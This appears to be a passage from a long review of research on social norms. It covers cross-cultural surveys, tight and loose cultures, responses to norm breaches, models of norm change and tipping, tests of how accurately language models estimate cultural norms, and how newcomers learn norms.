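The society scores have two limits. Answers to the nine dilemmas were related in the same way across societies, but answers to some dilemmas were higher or lower in particular societies than the overall score would predict. The scores therefore lack full measurement invariance, so two societies with equal scores may not have exactly the same priorities. The researchers also surveyed people they could easily reach, whose average age was 27 and at least 55% of whom were students. However, these samples differed between societies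 in their acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality in much the same way as nationally representative samples did (a correlation of .72), and the match was closer for religious belief (.81). These correlations suggest that the samples are reasonable for comparing values, but they do not directly test the ratings of everyday norms.

### Different weights or different measures

In this model, culture changes how much a fixed set of concerns matters. The earlier *Towards a computational model of social norms* (Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) also makes culture a parameter, but starts from values that a culture names and expects its members to keep track of, such as dignity, politeness or hospitality. It represents each value as a number, called a culture-sanctioned social metric, and following norms means keeping these numbers high. People also have other goals, and the metrics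 can conflict. For example, a generous act reduces the giver's wealth.

Each metric has five parameters: the culture, the metric's name, the person it describes, the person whose perspective is used, and the person who makes the estimate. In one example, a Hungarian businessman called János publicly admits a mistake to his Chinese partner, Chen. Chen estimates how much face János must feel he has lost, and may act to protect him. But János never learned the Chinese metric, so he has no such number in mind. A model with a single shared measure of politeness could not represent this misunderstanding.

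Metrics such as dignity change along S-shaped curves. People overlook minor offences, and beyond a certain point a worse offence makes hardly any further difference. For example, if an offence of size x lowers someone's dignity by 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), an offence of 0.1 lowers it by 0.02, one of 0.5 by 0.5, and one of 0.9 by 0.98.

Bölöni and colleagues apply the model to a scam at the Spanish Steps in Rome. A seller presses a flower on a tourist as if it were a gift, waits until she is used to having it, and then demands payment. Someone who cared only about money would refuse to pay, but the tourist also cares about her dignity and about being polite, so she may pay if she thinks the onlookers believe she agreed to buy the flower.

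This example uses four metrics (wealth, time, dignity and politeness), all from "Western" culture. It therefore illustrates how the model handles different perspectives but does not test it on different cultures. To extend it to other cultures, someone would have to design the curves for each culture's metrics by hand or collect enough data for a program to learn them.

The two approaches differ over what varies between cultures. Bölöni and colleagues allow cultures to weight the same metrics differently, but also to have different metrics or use the same word for different metrics. The survey found high agreement about concerns, which suggests that different weights are enough to explain how cultures differ over acts such as singing on a bus. But respondents could choose only from concerns the researchers supplied. Anyone who thought an act was wrong because it made somebody lose face had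 to call it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, or choose "other".

### Tight and loose cultures

Psychologists also describe cultures by their tightness. A tight culture has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while a loose one has weaker norms and more tolerance. In 2011, Michele Gelfand and colleagues compared the tightness of 33 nations, partly by using a scale of six questions, such as whether people in the respondent's country have many social norms to follow.

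Tightness overlaps with individualistic morality, since more individualistic societies tend to be more permissive and therefore looser. But Eriksson and colleagues found that looseness varies by behavior within a society. A society may be relaxed about cursing but comparatively strict about noise in a library, a difference that a single tightness score would hide.

One explanation for tightness is that societies threatened by war, disease or hunger need more coordination. In 2015 Roos, Gelfand, Nau and Lun published an evolutionary model of this idea. The common pot illustrates the reasoning in a much simplified form. Five players who all contribute end with 20 each, and five who all refuse end with 10 each. Suppose each player needs 5 to survive the winter. If a mild winter destroys 2 per player, both groups survive, so a group can survive without enforcing contributions. If a harsh winter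 destroys 8 per player, contributors keep 12, but those who refused keep only 2 and die. After a few harsh winters, only groups that enforce the norm are left.

In the 2015 model, populations under more threat developed stronger norms, which people followed more closely and enforced with heavier punishment. This also held for coordination norms, where several rules would work equally well. Threat can therefore explain how strictly a group enforces its rules, but not which of several equally good rules it has.

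### How people respond to a breach

Tight societies should also be more willing to punish. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) examined this by studying metanorms among 22,863 participants, most of them students. Of the ten acts presented, one was using up a shared resource, and four were out of place, such as singing in a library or listening to headphones at a funeral. Five were possibly excessive responses to someone else's behaviour, including physical aggression against a person who had insulted a man's mother.

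Participants rated how appropriate each act was and then how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future or doing nothing. The researchers measured approval of physical confrontation separately, based on the two scenarios in which someone used force against an offender.

Approval of physical confrontation was higher in tighter countries (a correlation of .50) and in those with a higher historical prevalence of infectious disease (.47), as the threat theory would predict. But it had almost no relation to the number of threats that participants saw to their society (.12). That result is not decisive, because participants were asked about current threats, and cultures may have become tight in response to much older ones. Approval was lower in countries with higher median incomes (−.67) and greater gender equality (−.72), and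 these correlations were among the strongest. These national characteristics tend to occur together, so 57 countries are too few to tell which of them matters.

In almost every country, the worse participants considered the act, the more appropriate they thought an angry remark, gossip or avoidance, and the less appropriate they thought doing nothing. Countries differed in which response had the highest average rating. It was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31.

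In Axelrod's metanorms game, agents punish anyone who ignores a breach. But in more than half of these countries, people considered ignoring the breach the most appropriate of the four responses. Most of the breaches were minor, however, and people may well demand that bystanders act against serious ones.

Models of norms also tend to represent a sanction as a single quantity, a loss that one person imposes on another. In this study, countries that approved more of one sanction did not necessarily approve more of the others. Approval of physical confrontation and approval of avoidance rose together (a correlation of .56), but countries that approved more of gossip approved less of physical confrontation (−.72), angry remarks (−.50) and avoidance (−.57). The researchers had adjusted each participant's ratings to the same overall average, which lowers such correlations, but probably not enough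 to produce a pattern this strong. A simulation calibrated on how often people confront offenders could therefore show almost no enforcement in a country where people enforce norms through gossip.

The type of breach mattered much less. Countries that were more approving of a given sanction against the person who used up the shared resource also tended to be more approving of it across all five ordinary breaches. The correlations were .92 for gossip, .79 for angry remarks and .66 for avoidance, though they are somewhat inflated because using up the shared resource is one of the five breaches. Still, people seem to apply similar rules of enforcement whether a breach harms the group or is merely out of place, as one would expect if sanctions can support almost any norm.

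The scenarios were hypothetical, but participants also reported how often they confronted, avoided or talked about people who did something inappropriate. In countries where participants approved more of a sanction, they also reported using it more, with correlations between .40 and .60.

### What language models miss

A language model might learn about cultural differences from text, without anyone choosing metrics or concerns for it. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four models against the survey of 90 societies. They asked each model to imagine people from a named society rating a behaviour in a particular situation, and to estimate their average rating. They asked each model every question five times.

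There are two ways to score the answers. One is to take a single society and see whether the model ranks the 150 situated behaviours as its people do. The other is to take a single situated behaviour and see whether the model ranks the societies correctly. A model can do very well on the first test and badly on the second, as these invented ratings show:

| | Survey: society A | Survey: society B | A minus B | Model: society A | Model: society B | A minus B |
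|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Kissing in a park | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Eating on a bus | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Singing in a library | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.9 | 0.1 |

The model's estimates are all within 0.5 points of the survey ratings on a scale that spans 5 points, and within each society they correlate with the survey at more than .95. Yet for three of the four acts, the model is wrong about which society is more permissive. On average, the two societies differ by 0.9 in the survey but by less than 0.3 in the model's estimates. The model scores well within each society because ratings differ much more between parties and libraries than between societies A and B. For the same reason, a program that ignored cultural differences and gave every society the world average would also get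 most ratings roughly right.

The four real models showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of measured differences | Average correlation across societies | Average correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 |

Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of this. Even after correcting for it, the models' estimated differences were only 47% to 54% of the real ones. Also correcting for inconsistency in the models' answers raised the correlations across societies to between .26 and .40.

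The models understated the differences between societies, but not simply because they avoided extreme numbers. Within a society, they spread their ratings of the 150 situated behaviours 33% to 58% more widely than people did.

The models were much more accurate about some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. All four models were more accurate about acts that people often called vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed over each act. The researchers had found this pattern in GPT-5 and predicted it for the other three models before testing them. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar acts, so models have more evidence to learn from. They treat this explanation as provisional because the survey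 covered only 15 behaviours.

Asking a model about a society in that society's own language does not consistently make its estimates more accurate. In a test of 30 situated behaviours in 16 societies, using the local language raised correlations across societies by .04 to .12. It also increased the estimated differences between societies, closing 22% to 69% of the gap to the measured ones, though larger differences are not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, using a society's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the survey for only two of the four models. The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is particularly clear because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

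When the prompt did not name a society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia. But for each model, the surveyed norms of at least three other societies were closer to these answers than those of the United States were. The models therefore default to their own estimates of a Western society's norms, which may differ from those of any real society.

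The models were also more accurate about more developed societies, but this may not mean that they had learned more about them. More developed societies tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable acts, and both make ratings easier to estimate. Accounting for these two factors removed most of the difference in accuracy, and in some models all of it.

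Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it but don't use it when asked for a number. Other wordings and another response scale gave similar results. Eriksson and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

### Whether a country is the right unit

These studies mostly compare countries, but the group that holds a norm may be a village, a profession or a religious community spread over several countries. Not all of the survey's 90 societies are countries. It combined several Caribbean countries into one society and counted Martinique, part of France, as another.

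Some evidence suggests that countries are useful units for comparing norms. The 57-society study included students from more than one city in ten countries, and people outside the main student samples in 31 countries. Views on how to respond to a broken norm tended to differ much less between cities in the same country, or between students and others there, than between countries. Countries' tightness also seems fairly stable. In 26 societies, scores from the global survey correlated at .71 with those from Gelfand and colleagues' study two decades earlier. People in one country usually share laws, schools and media, which may partly explain these patterns.

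But the 2021 study notes that it recruited in cities with universities, so it could not measure differences between town and country or between rich and poor. The global survey has a similar problem. In 54 of its societies, the averages for students alone had a correlation of .98 with those for the whole sample, but the two were bound to be similar because students made up most of the sample.

A national average can hide differences within a country, and an unrepresentative survey can get even that average wrong. Suppose 30% of a country's people are young city dwellers who rate kissing in a park at 1.2 on average, and everyone else rates it at −0.8. The national average is −0.2, or mild disapproval. If young city dwellers make up 70% of a survey's respondents, the survey average is 0.6, or mild approval. Neither average describes how people in a city park or a village would react to a couple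 kissing.

The average of people's personal ratings may differ from the norm they enforce, as it would for Bicchieri's veil rule. To detect this difference, researchers would also have to ask respondents which group they have in mind and what they think others in it would say.

A modeller can still use a country as a starting point. One method is to estimate a rating for the whole world, then add adjustments for the country and the group, keeping each adjustment small until there is enough data to support a larger one. An agent with no information about a village would start with the national figure and revise its estimate as it observed the villagers. The surveys provide data for the world and for countries, but researchers would still have to collect data on most groups within countries.

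## How norms change over time

Even a good estimate of a village's norms will go out of date. Norms change in at least three ways. Drift happens when many people revise their views a little and the group's average moves over the years. Tipping happens when a norm that seemed secure collapses quickly once enough people have abandoned it. Deliberate reform happens when a government or campaigners set out to replace a norm. These can overlap. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) point out in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* that the laws that set off a change often result from attitudes that had already begun to shift.

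### Everyday norms twenty years apart

Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings from their 2023–2024 global survey with ratings that Gelfand and colleagues collected between 2000 and 2003. The two surveys share 12 behaviours and ten situations, which combine into 120 situated behaviours. Data from both periods exist for 26 societies, but the main analysis covers only the 22 in the sample the researchers had committed to in advance. The figures below are for those 22, on the scale that spans 5 points.

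| Behaviour | Mean change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Most norms changed very little. Acts that people considered inappropriate twenty years ago are still seen as inappropriate today, and ratings for talking, singing and bargaining hardly changed. The small changes were similar across societies, so they are unlikely to be noise.

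Because the comparison has only two points in time, it cannot show whether acceptance of crying grew steadily, grew all at once, or rose and fell in between. An average over 22 societies would also look smooth if each society had changed suddenly in a different year.

### Differences between societies as a forecast

The researchers had predicted the direction of change from the differences between societies. They assumed that the world is moving towards individualistic morality, which prioritizes protecting individuals over holding the group together. If so, a society today should differ from its earlier self as a more individualistic society differs from a less individualistic one.

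| | Effect of one more point of individualistic morality | Change from 2000–2003 to 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of an average act | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Extra effect per unit of vulgarity | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Extra effect per unit of general inconsiderateness | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Extra effect per unit of inconsiderateness in the particular situation | −0.10 | +0.04 |

The prediction was right about the average act and about generally inconsiderate behaviour, but not about vulgarity. More individualistic societies tolerate vulgar acts more, yet people became less tolerant of them over time. The last row also goes against the prediction, though that result reversed when the researchers excluded participants who had failed an attention check.

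The result for vulgarity is a tendency across 12 behaviours, after allowing for how inconsiderate each one is, and it does not hold for every vulgar act. Eriksson and colleagues cite cursing as a vulgar behaviour that lost acceptance, but its average rating rose slightly in their table.

The sizes of the changes do not fit the prediction well either. If only individualistic morality had changed, each figure in the right-hand column would be the same multiple of the figure beside it. The first row implies that individualistic morality rose by about 0.1 points (0.03 divided by 0.28). If both analyses measure the concern in the same units, that rise should have produced a figure of about −0.01 for general inconsiderateness, but the actual figure was −0.15. Nobody can check the assumed rise directly, because the researchers developed their scale of individualistic morality for the new survey.

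They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, so that growing concern for others makes them stricter about it. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It is risky for modellers to predict future norms from present differences between countries. Someone who assumed that other countries would become like Sweden was in 2003 would have wrongly expected vulgar acts to gain acceptance.

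### Fifty years in the United States

A longer comparison exists for the United States. In January 2023, Eriksson and colleagues asked 555 Americans to rate everyday behaviours in the same 15 situations and on the same scale from 0 to 9 that Price and Bouffard had used in 1974. They compared 14 behaviours, leaving out sleeping because it is not a conscious act.

Ratings generally fell, most of all for fighting and arguing. To explain the pattern, the researchers asked participants how loud, aggressive and pleasurable each behaviour is and how much space it takes up. They combined the answers into an index from 1 to 5, where a high score means the behaviour is pleasant for the person doing it and bothers nobody else. The index accounted for 64% of the variation in rating changes. Each extra point on the index was associated with a rating change that was 0.55 points more favourable. Fighting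 scores about 1.5 and reading about 4.5, so this relationship predicts that the rating for fighting fell about 1.6 points further than the rating for reading.

When the researchers separated the two parts of the index, the burden on bystanders predicted the change, but pleasure did not. They suggest that people often tell one another "don't do that, it's disturbing other people" but seldom defend an act by saying they enjoy it.

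The comparison covers only fourteen behaviours, and the raters in 1974 were all students, whereas those in 2023 were more varied. The researchers doubt that the change in raters matters, because ratings from younger and older Americans, and from liberals and conservatives, now correlate at .97 or more. But two groups' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one group is more lenient about every behaviour. The general fall in ratings is therefore less certain than the finding about which behaviours' ratings fell most.

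### Which side has the better arguments

If people change their minds partly because of what others say to them, the arguments available to each side may determine which way a norm drifts. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and colleagues tested moral argument theory, which builds on this idea, against half a century of change in American opinion on a broad set of moral issues, including gender roles, abortion and freedom of speech. According to Eriksson and colleagues' summary, support had grown for the positions that people could defend by appealing to harm and fairness.

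In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to 94 societies. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only some people. They call these people moral conservatives and everyone else moral liberals. A position has an argument advantage if more of the widely persuasive arguments support it than oppose it.

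In a simple example, 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split over an issue, and in each round a tenth of them hear an argument from a randomly chosen person. Of the 500 liberals who reject the position with the advantage, 50 hear an argument, and 25 of those hear one in its favour. If such arguments succeed 40% of the time, 10 people adopt the position. Of the 500 liberals who already hold it, 25 hear an argument against it. If those arguments succeed 20% of the time, 5 people abandon it. Support among liberals therefore rises from 50% to 50.5% in one round.

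Among conservatives, both kinds of argument succeed 40% of the time, so 10 people switch each way and their overall support stays the same in the first round. In later rounds, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the position, because more liberals now hold it, and they begin to adopt it too. Support among conservatives changes by *dsq*(*l* − *c*) in each round, where *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position, *q* is the share of liberals in the population, *d* is the chance of hearing an argument and *s* is the chance that it succeeds. Their support therefore grows faster when liberals make up a larger share of the population.

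To measure argument advantages, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side of 33 issues. The two countries' answers agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then compared the advantages with changes in international opinion surveys since the 1980s and found a correlation of .63 across all 33 issues. Acceptance of homosexuality had one of the largest advantages, and the odds that a person accepts it grew by a factor of 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance of 40% would rise to 56% in ten years.

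The theory does much better when one side has a large advantage. Across all 33 issues, advantages run from −0.53 to 0.57. Opinion moved in the predicted direction on 13 of the 16 issues with an advantage of at least 0.3 either way, but on only 6 of the other 17. The 13 successes are not independent, because some issues appear twice in different words, such as "homosexuality can be justified" and "homosexual relations are wrong".

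The theory's clearest failure is equal rights for immigrants, which lost support despite an argument advantage of 0.47. The theory holds arguments fixed, so it cannot represent a public that begins to apply new arguments to an old issue. Participants also rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, so a position might have seemed easier to defend because it had already won. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

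### Five influences on one choice

Arguments change what people think is right, but people do not always act on that. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, describe a person who chooses an action *x* to maximise

u = π(x, x̃) − A₁(x − y)² − A₂(x − ỹ)² − A₃(x − x̃)² − A₄(x − G)²

The terms stand for five influences:

- π is the material payoff, which depends on her action and on x̃, her empirical expectation of what others will do.
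- *y* is her personal norm, the action she considers right apart from payoffs and other people's influence.
- ỹ is her normative expectation, the action she believes others think she should take. Departing from it brings disapproval.
- x̃ appears again because she dislikes acting differently from others.
- *G* is the action that an authority prescribes, such as a government or a church.

The weights A₁ to A₄ measure how much each departure bothers her. They differ between people but stay constant over time, while personal norms and expectations change with new information.

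Alger and colleagues mention people who learn about the benefits of hand hygiene. Suppose that everyone in an office washes their hands twice a day and thinks that is right. No authority is involved, and washing doesn't affect anyone's material payoff. If A₁ and A₂ are 1 and A₃ is 2, the best choice is a weighted average of *y*, ỹ and x̃. Everyone then learns about infections and comes to believe that ten times a day is right. On the first day they wash (10 + 2 + 2 × 2)/4 = 4 times, because each still expects the others to wash twice. If they then take what they saw as a guide to both what others do and what others expect, they wash 5.5 times the next day, then about 6.6, and gradually approach 10.

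In this example, the influence of colleagues slows the change but does not affect the final number of washes. Authority does affect that number, so if the employer prescribes six washes and A₄ is also 1, the office settles at eight.

The outcome is different when people can only choose between two actions. Suppose the members of a club must wear a green hat to dinner, and they have the same weights as the office workers. They all come to think the hats are silly, and each expects a share *p* of the others to come bareheaded and to approve of it. The penalty for going bareheaded is then 3(1 − *p*)², because it conflicts with what others do and expect. The penalty for wearing the hat is 1 + 3*p*², because it also conflicts with the member's own opinion. The two penalties are equal when *p* is one third, and below that, wearing the hat has the lower penalty. So if nobody is bareheaded yet, everyone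 keeps wearing the hat, even though they all think it is silly.

This contrast holds for a broader class of models. In *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, Sontuoso (2024) reports that when people want to behave similarly and choose between separate options, as with a dress code, several patterns of behavior can be stable. When they choose from a continuous range, as with the size of a tip, they converge on one pattern regardless of where they start. Norms about amounts should therefore tend to change gradually, and norms about yes-or-no choices should tend to stay stable and then change suddenly.

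Alger and colleagues offer a framework but do not estimate its weights from data. With five influences and unknown weights, a modeller could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. To test the framework, someone would have to measure the weights and expectations first and then predict what people will do.

### A cascade among ten people

A member's threshold is the share of others who must have taken off their hats before she takes off hers. According to VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, threshold models assume that a person's willingness to break a norm depends on the proportion of others who have already broken it. People's thresholds usually differ, and small differences in how they are distributed can greatly change the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with the example of a crowd of a hundred potential rioters, but ten diners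 are enough to show it.

Suppose the club has ten members and meets for dinner once a month. One member will come without a hat whatever the others do. A second will do so if she saw at least one bare head at the previous dinner, a third if he saw at least two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to have seen nine. One member is bareheaded at the first dinner, two are at the second, and by the tenth dinner nobody wears a hat.

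If the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first member would still come bareheaded, but nobody would join him, because everyone else needs to see at least two bare heads. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, so an opinion survey would hardly distinguish the two clubs, even though only the original one abandons its norm.

An accident could still overturn the norm in the second club. Suppose that at the fifth dinner its most traditional member, whose threshold is 9, arrives bareheaded because he left his hat on the train. The others see two bare heads. At the sixth dinner he has a new hat, but the two members with a threshold of 2 come without theirs, which makes three bare heads. The member with a threshold of 3 joins them at the seventh dinner, and by the thirteenth even the traditionalist has given up his hat. Nobody's opinion of hats had changed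 before the cascade began, so a forecaster who knew every threshold would still have needed to foresee the lost hat to predict it. *The emergence of consensus* describes the same fragility in real societies, where apparently small shocks can shift behaviour from one equilibrium to another.

### False beliefs about other people's views

Thresholds depend on what people believe about one another, and those beliefs may be wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil rule, most people privately reject a norm that they think others support.

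Imagine a third club in which all ten members dislike the hat, and wearing it is a burden of 5 to each. Each member believes that eight of the other nine support the rule, and expects to lose 1 for every supporter who sees her without a hat. She therefore expects to lose 8 by coming bareheaded, so she wears the hat. She then sees nine other hats, which seems to confirm her belief. If a metanorm also requires members to be cold to anyone without a hat, they may enforce the rule too, and so give one another more false evidence that they support it.

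This norm can collapse without any member changing their opinion of hats. If the club holds a secret ballot and announces that nobody supports the rule, the expected loss falls from 8 to 0 and everyone can come to the next dinner without a hat. One member who comes without a hat could have a similar effect if the others notice that nobody treats her coldly. Once they believe that fewer than five of the others support the rule, they stop wearing hats too.

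Andrighetto and Vriens describe survey methods that could give warning of such a collapse by asking people for their own views and paying them for accurate guesses about everyone else's. They also discuss a proposal to judge a norm's strength by both how much members' expectations agree and how accurate they are. In the third club, the members' expectations agree perfectly but are all wrong. A program that learned only from their behaviour would rate the norm as very strong the evening before the ballot.

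The same ballot could strengthen a norm that people do support. If members had believed that only four of the others favoured wearing the hat, and the ballot showed that eight did, anyone who had been coming without a hat would have a reason to wear one.

### Committed minorities

Some people push for a new norm whatever others do. In a threshold model, they have a threshold of zero and never abandon the new norm. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many such people it takes to overturn a convention.

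Researchers recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Members saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

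The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. When the minority was below 25%, on average only 6% of the other members used the new name at the end. When it was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other members did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a model in which each person remembers about 12 recent partners and uses the name that seems most likely to match. If only the confederates use the new name and they make up 20% of the group, the chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 0.4%. If they make up 25%, the chance is about 1.4%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a modest increase in the confederates' share can start a cascade.

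They stress that 25% is not universal. Their model gives a higher threshold when people have longer memories, though still well below half. The participants had no attachment to the old name, and nobody thought it wrong to use another. By Bicchieri's definition, the name was a convention, since people needed only an empirical expectation to follow it. Andrighetto and Vriens note that most tipping models concern conventions, and that theoretical estimates of the minority needed range from 3% to 40%.

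Andrighetto and Vriens describe an experiment from *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) in which participants chose between Blue and Green and earned points for choosing the same colour as others. Blue was worth more to everyone at first, so it became the norm. The researchers then gradually made Green more valuable to some participants, who had to weigh that gain against the points they would forgo by not conforming. A threshold model put the tipping point at 35% and correctly predicted whether 23 of the 24 experimental societies would tip.

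That is an impressive record, but the researchers had set the payoffs themselves and knew what each participant stood to gain. Outside a laboratory, a forecaster has to estimate those gains and the penalties people expect. Andreoni and colleagues also found that when participants could set the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, so detrimental norms persisted. The participants who started a change tended to dislike conformity more and be more willing to take risks.

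Programs can form conventions in a similar way. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises a 2025 study in which Ashery and colleagues had small populations of language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen models each picked a word from a short list and received a reward if the words matched or a penalty if they did not. The whole population came to agree on one word, although the models only interacted in pairs. Sometimes this was a word that a single model was unlikely to choose alone. Testing one model in isolation may therefore fail to predict the conventions that many copies of it would form together.

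### Deliberate reform

Reformers can try to change any of the influences in Alger and colleagues' equation. A law changes what authority prescribes, and a fine also changes the material payoff. A health campaign may change personal norms. Andrighetto and Vriens consider it much easier to change what people expect of one another than what they themselves think is right. They argue that a reformer only needs to persuade enough first movers to bring the group to its tipping point.

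Conflicts between norms may determine who those first movers are. *Psychological processes underlying normative transformation and social change* (2025) argues that social change often begins with such tension, for instance when a group's norms conflict with those of the wider society or with its members' own preferences.

Some of the research that *Social norm change* introduces found that attempts to change a norm can also backfire. The equation suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a notice in an office kitchen reads "Most people leave dirty cups in the sink. Please wash yours." It tells readers that their colleagues want clean cups, which strengthens the normative expectation. But it also tells them that most colleagues do not wash up, which weakens the empirical expectation. If readers care more about acting like their colleagues than about avoiding disapproval, the notice will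 lead them to leave more cups in the sink.

A reformer can fail even when everyone wants the change, because nobody wants to go first. In the experiment with Blue and Green, participants often kept a harmful norm to avoid the losses they would face while some people had switched and others had not. Policies that gave them a common understanding of the benefits of changing helped them abandon it. Telling each member of a hat club in private that hats are silly would not create this common understanding, because no member would know that the others had heard the same thing.

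### Direction, timing and final state

The direction of change is the easiest of these to forecast, at least when one side has much better arguments or an act plainly bothers other people. Timing is much harder. Two clubs with almost the same thresholds can behave differently, and a chance event such as a lost hat can start a cascade in any month. Sontuoso warns that in some evolutionary models, small changes in the parameters alter the outcome so much that the predictions are nearly unfalsifiable. Moral argument theory ranks issues by how fast opinion should move, but it doesn't predict when opinion on any one of them will change.

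Knowing the direction in which a norm is changing is not enough to predict its final state. In Strimling and colleagues' equations, even a slight argument advantage eventually leads every liberal and every conservative to the same position. Taken literally, the model predicts unanimity on all 33 issues, which hardly anyone would expect, so it is better read as a description of the next few decades. Yes-or-no norms may have several possible final states, and which one a group reaches depends on where it starts and what disturbs it.

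A language model might have learned some of this history, since people write about how manners have changed. The test of four language models against the global survey cannot show whether they have, because it used only the ratings from 2023–2024. Researchers could use the two waves to test this by asking a model to estimate the ratings for 2002 and for 2023, then comparing the difference with the measured change. As in comparisons between societies, they would have to score the change rather than the ratings, because a model that gave the same answers for both dates would come close on nearly every rating.

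## Learning norms from behaviour and sanctions

Someone who joins an unfamiliar group can rarely look up its norms, and a survey from a few years ago may be out of date. She has to infer them from what members say, what they do and how they treat one another. This is called norm learning. Normative competence is the ability to find out and follow the norms that an unfamiliar group enforces.

Norms are hard to learn from behaviour because the same behaviour can come from a norm, a desire or a habit. Malle and colleagues observe that on a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue at the ice-cream stand, but only the queueing follows a norm. A learner that relied only on how common each behaviour is could mistake eating ice cream for a requirement, or queueing for something people enjoy.

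All three explanations predict that people will do the same tomorrow, but they differ on what happens when somebody acts differently. Nobody minds if a visitor eats an apple instead, but people object if she goes straight to the front of the queue.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for a norm into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

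Instructions are the most direct evidence of norms. A remark such as "Everybody here is making a donation" shows how common a practice is, and the choice between "suggested" and "required" shows how strongly the group demands it. But signs are rare (few places display even their laws), and people may state norms aloud even more rarely.

Behaviour is much easier to observe than sanctions. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether people clear away their own dishes, and from the age of two or three, children readily infer norms from what others do. However, when people obey a prohibition, there is no behaviour to observe. Nobody in the cafeteria takes food from a stranger's plate or juggles the cutlery, so watching doesn't reveal which is forbidden. Uniformity is a partial clue to a norm, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. It can also mislead,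 because nearly everyone opens a door by its handle even though no norm requires it.

The consequences of an act help a learner tell norms from desires. Everybody would rather be served at once, so people who wait are giving something up, which suggests a norm. An act that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. If an act that harms others is rare, such as taking someone's ice cream, that suggests a prohibition. To use this evidence, a learner has to know what people want and what else they could have done. Looking for benefits to others also fails to identify silly rules, which benefit nobody directly.

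Disapproval is the clearest sign of a norm. When someone scolds a queue-jumper, everyone present learns that there is a rule, and the force of the scolding shows how much people care about it. But a learner can observe this only when someone breaks the rule, which seldom happens in communities that follow their norms closely. Designers would most like to train robots in those communities.

Approval is less useful, because people rarely praise others for merely doing what a norm requires, such as standing in line. Praise tends to go to acts that exceed a norm, such as giving away an umbrella. A learner who took praise as a sign of duty might therefore conclude that such acts are required and that queueing is optional.

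Asking people about norms doesn't entirely fill these gaps. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, asked 80 people to name either prescriptions or prohibitions for pictures of everyday scenes. People named about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. In a second experiment, participants were also slower to recognise prohibitions. So prohibitions, which are the hardest norms to observe, also come to mind less readily. However, they carry over from one scene to another more often than prescriptions, which rarely do. Only 37 of the 80 most commonly named prohibitions belonged to a single scene. Prohibitions are therefore a good starting point for a designer who has to supply some norms in advance.

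### How much each observation counts

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such evidence. The learner starts with a probability that a rule exists, then multiplies the odds by how much likelier each observation is if the rule exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a newcomer to an office canteen wonders whether people have to return their trays. She starts with a probability of 0.1, and estimates what she would see each time someone finishes lunch:

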